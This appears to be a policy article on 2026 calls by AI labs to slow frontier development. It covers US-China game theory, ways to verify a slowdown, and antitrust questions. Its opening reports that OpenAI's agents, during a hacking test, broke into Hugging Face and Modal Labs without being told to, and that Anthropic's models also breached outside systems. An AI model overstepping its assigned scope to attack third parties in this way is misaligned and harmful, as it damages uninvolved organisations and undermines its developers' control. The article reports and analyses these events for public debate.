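The agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training models. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased model.

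OpenAI had told the agents to do well on a hacking test, so it isn't surprising that they hacked, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The damage was small. The company running the test took longer to notice the attack than Hugging Face did. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems during security tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

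### What the companies asked for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list saved that day had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

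The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their main concern was AI that builds its own successors. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Research on how to verify a slowdown does not delay any model, so the argument for acceleration is not a reason to oppose the request.

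Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach showed what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

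He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how models are trained as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
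2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the same commitment and that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

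Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. This is a good answer to the question of what developers would do with the extra time, although nobody can know in advance how much safer a year of research would make the next models.

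*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, supported the essay the same day. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

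Some people doubted that the companies meant it. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that his example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements. A company can consistently support one national rule and oppose separate state ones, but if it defeats state audit bills before Congress passes a national rule, it has fewer obligations in the meantime.

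The warnings from employees are harder to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

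### The refusals

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." House Speaker Mike Johnson also objected that China would not pause.

Neither *Pacing the Frontier* nor Amodei's essay asked for an immediate pause, so Bessent's objection was partly irrelevant. But a long slowdown can also use up a lead. If American developers worked at half speed for 14 months while Chinese developers kept their pace, the average American lead of seven months would disappear, and Amodei's extra year would more than use it up.

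AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counters that a slowdown in America alone would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. How much this helps depends on how far Chinese progress relies on those models. If American developers took 12 months longer than planned, the United States would stay ahead only if Chinese developers were delayed by more than five months. Chinese companies do copy American models by distillation, but nobody has measured its contribution well enough to be sure the delay would be that long. A shorter slowdown is much easier to defend, because a two-month delay would only reduce the American lead from seven months to five, even if Chinese developers lost no time at all.

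President Trump objected more broadly, calling the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September and declaring that whoever wins AI wins. He described the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But Amodei's plan also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China, which Beijing would be unlikely to welcome.

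David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that companies worried about their own models were free to slow down alone. He suspected that they really wanted protection from competitors and liability. No law stops a company from pausing, and OpenAI did stop training after the breach. But a company that pauses while others continue loses customers and researchers, and the industry hardly slows down. *Pacing the Frontier* cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone.

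The AI companies' problem is partly competition between American companies, which Congress could solve without China's cooperation. Coxon complained about a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose offices are in the same city. A law that slowed every American developer by two months would relieve the pressure on them all and still leave the country ahead. Bessent's objection applies to a slowdown long enough for China to catch up.

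Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought the risks were exaggerated. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips during a slowdown, but his objection is still worth answering on its merits, because the case for slowing down depends on how dangerous racing is. Huang and OpenAI's leaders had also talked that month about the arrival of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is close needs a good reason to think it is safe, and the Hugging Face breach is evidence that developers can't yet reliably contain weaker systems.

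Trump's position shifted during the autumn, and his administration accepted some means of checking on AI companies but no limit on their speed. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation.

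### When racing is the best choice

Bessent's reasoning can be correct, depending on how dangerous racing is. The example below treats each country as a single player that either races or slows down. The scores are invented and show only the American side, since China's are the mirror image. Leading is worth 100, a safe outcome in which neither country leads is worth 70, falling behind is worth 20 and a disaster is worth 0. If both countries slow down, there is no disaster.

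Suppose first that racing is fairly safe. If one country races, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and if both race it is 20 per cent. The American score for racing while China slows down is then 90 per cent of 100, or 90. The other scores follow in the same way:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows down** | 70 | 18 |
| **America races** | 90 | 56 |

America scores higher by racing whether China slows down (90 against 70) or races (56 against 18). China's officials reason the same way, so both countries race and score 56, when they could have scored 70 by both slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to the laboratories. A promise from Beijing to slow down would not change the American choice here, because America would gain by racing even if it believed the promise.

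Now suppose that racing is much more dangerous, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster if one country races and 60 per cent if both do:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows down** | 70 | 12 |
| **America races** | 60 | 28 |

Racing is still better for America if China races, but slowing down is better if China does too. Each country would stop if it were sure that the other had. With these scores, America should slow down if it is more than about 62 per cent confident that China will.

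The first situation turns into the second when the chance of disaster from one country racing alone passes 30 per cent. That threshold depends on what the country stands to gain or lose:

- If leads in AI fade quickly, so that leading is worth only 75, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent.
- If the disaster is human extinction and an official scores it at −200 instead of 0, the threshold is 10 per cent. Hubinger's estimate of the danger is above that, although he was estimating the risk from AI in general.

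Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead amounts to scoring second place at 0 instead of 20. That makes slowing down alone look even worse, but it doesn't change what America should do if China slows down too. In the dangerous case, even someone who shares his fear of China should therefore want a way to confirm that China has slowed down. An official who feared second place less could favor slowing down alone. If falling behind were worth 50, America would score 30 by slowing down alone in the dangerous case, slightly more than the 28 it gets when both countries race.

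Inspections could help in the first situation as well, if they catch cheating early. Suppose both countries agree to slow down and one cheats. If inspectors discover this soon enough for the other to resume racing, the cheater ends up with 56 instead of 90. A country then does better by keeping the agreement if inspectors have more than a 59 per cent chance of catching cheating in time.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

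Anthropic wrote in its June report that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. In a passage that Goldstein quotes, the company explained why this is harder than checking a missile treaty. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", they use general-purpose equipment, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Earlier inspection systems also took decades to build.

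Inspectors could check three things:

| What to check | How | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The number of AI chips | Chipmakers' sales records, serial numbers and physical counts | A reliable starting figure for China, where perhaps a third of the computing power came from smugglers |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | Permission for foreign inspectors to go inside |
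| Training runs | Computer logs, saved copies of a model during training, and evaluators inside the company | A proven way to tell training from other work without exposing trade secrets |

By a rough calculation, inspectors could miss a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, if their count of China's chips was off by only 5 per cent. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s, which is 5 per cent of the chips in China by the estimate based on Epoch AI's figures, could then complete the run in about 29 days. A run ten times as large would take the same cluster almost ten months, or half of all China's chips a month. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of catching the largest runs than those near the threshold.

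Large data centres are hard to hide because 100,000 of these chips and their cooling systems use over 100 megawatts of power. But a satellite can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector with access to the computers could find out, for example by repeating a short stretch of training to check the company's records. Companies would resist this because the inspector might learn how the model works, and governments because the inspector might be a spy.

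Automated AI research would be harder still to monitor, because an AI agent improving the next model looks much like one writing software for a customer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. The limit on scale is much easier to check. The blog Continuations argues that even a coarse agreement would cause a significant delay, because recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding computing capacity. If this is right, governments could start by restricting the construction of new data centres, which they can already see. Under such a deal, however, developers could keep improving their methods on the chips they have.

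Embedded evaluators could check the research that satellites miss, and Anthropic has begun working with some. So far, they can only help Americans check on American companies. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit's findings, and Washington would be just as wary of an evaluator chosen by the Chinese government. The two countries would need either joint teams or technical checks that don't depend on trust.

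The tools that the employees asked for in July are still missing. The American government could fund their development now without slowing any company. Even if it never makes a deal, it needs better chip counts to enforce its export controls.

### Beijing, Europe and the September summit

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry joined the official attacks on Amodei's plan. Trump thought the plan helped China, while Chinese state media called it a way to contain China.

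Hsiao reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option, though Amodei had not proposed halting it. Europe's cooperation would matter most for monitoring the supply of chips, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

Trump met Xi Jinping on 25 September, during Xi's state visit to the United States. They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and their governments planned a dialogue on AI for November. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. But by early December, the two countries had not agreed to limit the pace of AI development.

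A channel for incidents could still prevent a serious mistake. If agents from an American laboratory had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack by the American government. The Americans could quickly call to explain, but only if they knew what had happened. In July, OpenAI took days to connect the breach with its own test, so the hotline's usefulness will depend on how well the companies monitor their agents.

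The Cold War is a hopeful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and inspectors did not routinely visit missile sites until after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An AI agreement may therefore need to begin with whatever each side can check without on-site inspections. But the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a test ban for years before signing one, while American and Chinese officials have barely started talking about AI, and AI models improve much faster than missiles did.

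### The antitrust dispute

American companies also risk breaking the law if they agree to slow down. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because their customers then pay more or wait longer. A joint timetable for releasing better AI models could look much like an agreement between car makers to build fewer cars. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society said protected public safety. The justices said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

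Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026).

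The subscribers will have to prove an agreement existed. Courts usually want more than evidence that competitors said or did similar things at about the same time. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and much of what the four leaders said was a request for government action. A private deal on release dates would have far less legal protection.

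Critics of the waiver distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, so a slowdown could preserve its position. If companies had to agree on a pace, they would also decide how fast their smaller competitors could move.

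Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for much of the safety work, because sharing information doesn't reduce anyone's output, for example if OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped. Companies need legal protection mainly for limits on how fast they improve their models, and a law that set the same limits for everyone would make a private agreement unnecessary. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Legislation would address part of Sacks's criticism, since Congress would set the limits and could leave the companies fully liable for any harm they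 cause.

### Amodei's condition

Amodei distinguishes between slowing down and pausing, which his opponents often conflate. He wants to slow down now, but he would support a full pause only as part of a freeze that includes China and that each side can verify. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports this position and his warning against the United States delaying alone. In November, Amodei had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A verified freeze would remove that objection, but not his other one, that a pause would delay cures for diseases and other benefits.

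This condition fits the second payoff table, where each country does best to stop if it knows the other has stopped. Amodei and Bessent both reject a pause by America alone, but Bessent assumes that China will refuse, while Amodei wants to find out. Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's June proposal concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. Goldstein notes that Anthropic's discussion of how to manage the danger did not mention China, and he doubts that Beijing would agree, because it is determined to erase the American lead in computing power.

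Amodei's support for chip controls makes agreement harder. If both countries froze development today, the United States would keep its lead, and if the controls stayed in place, China could not easily catch up afterwards. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development to secure a deal that limits both sides. The threat gives Beijing a reason to agree only if Washington would ease the pressure in return. Washington might sell China more chips as inspectors confirm that it is keeping to the limits, but China could use those chips to race if it later broke the agreement.
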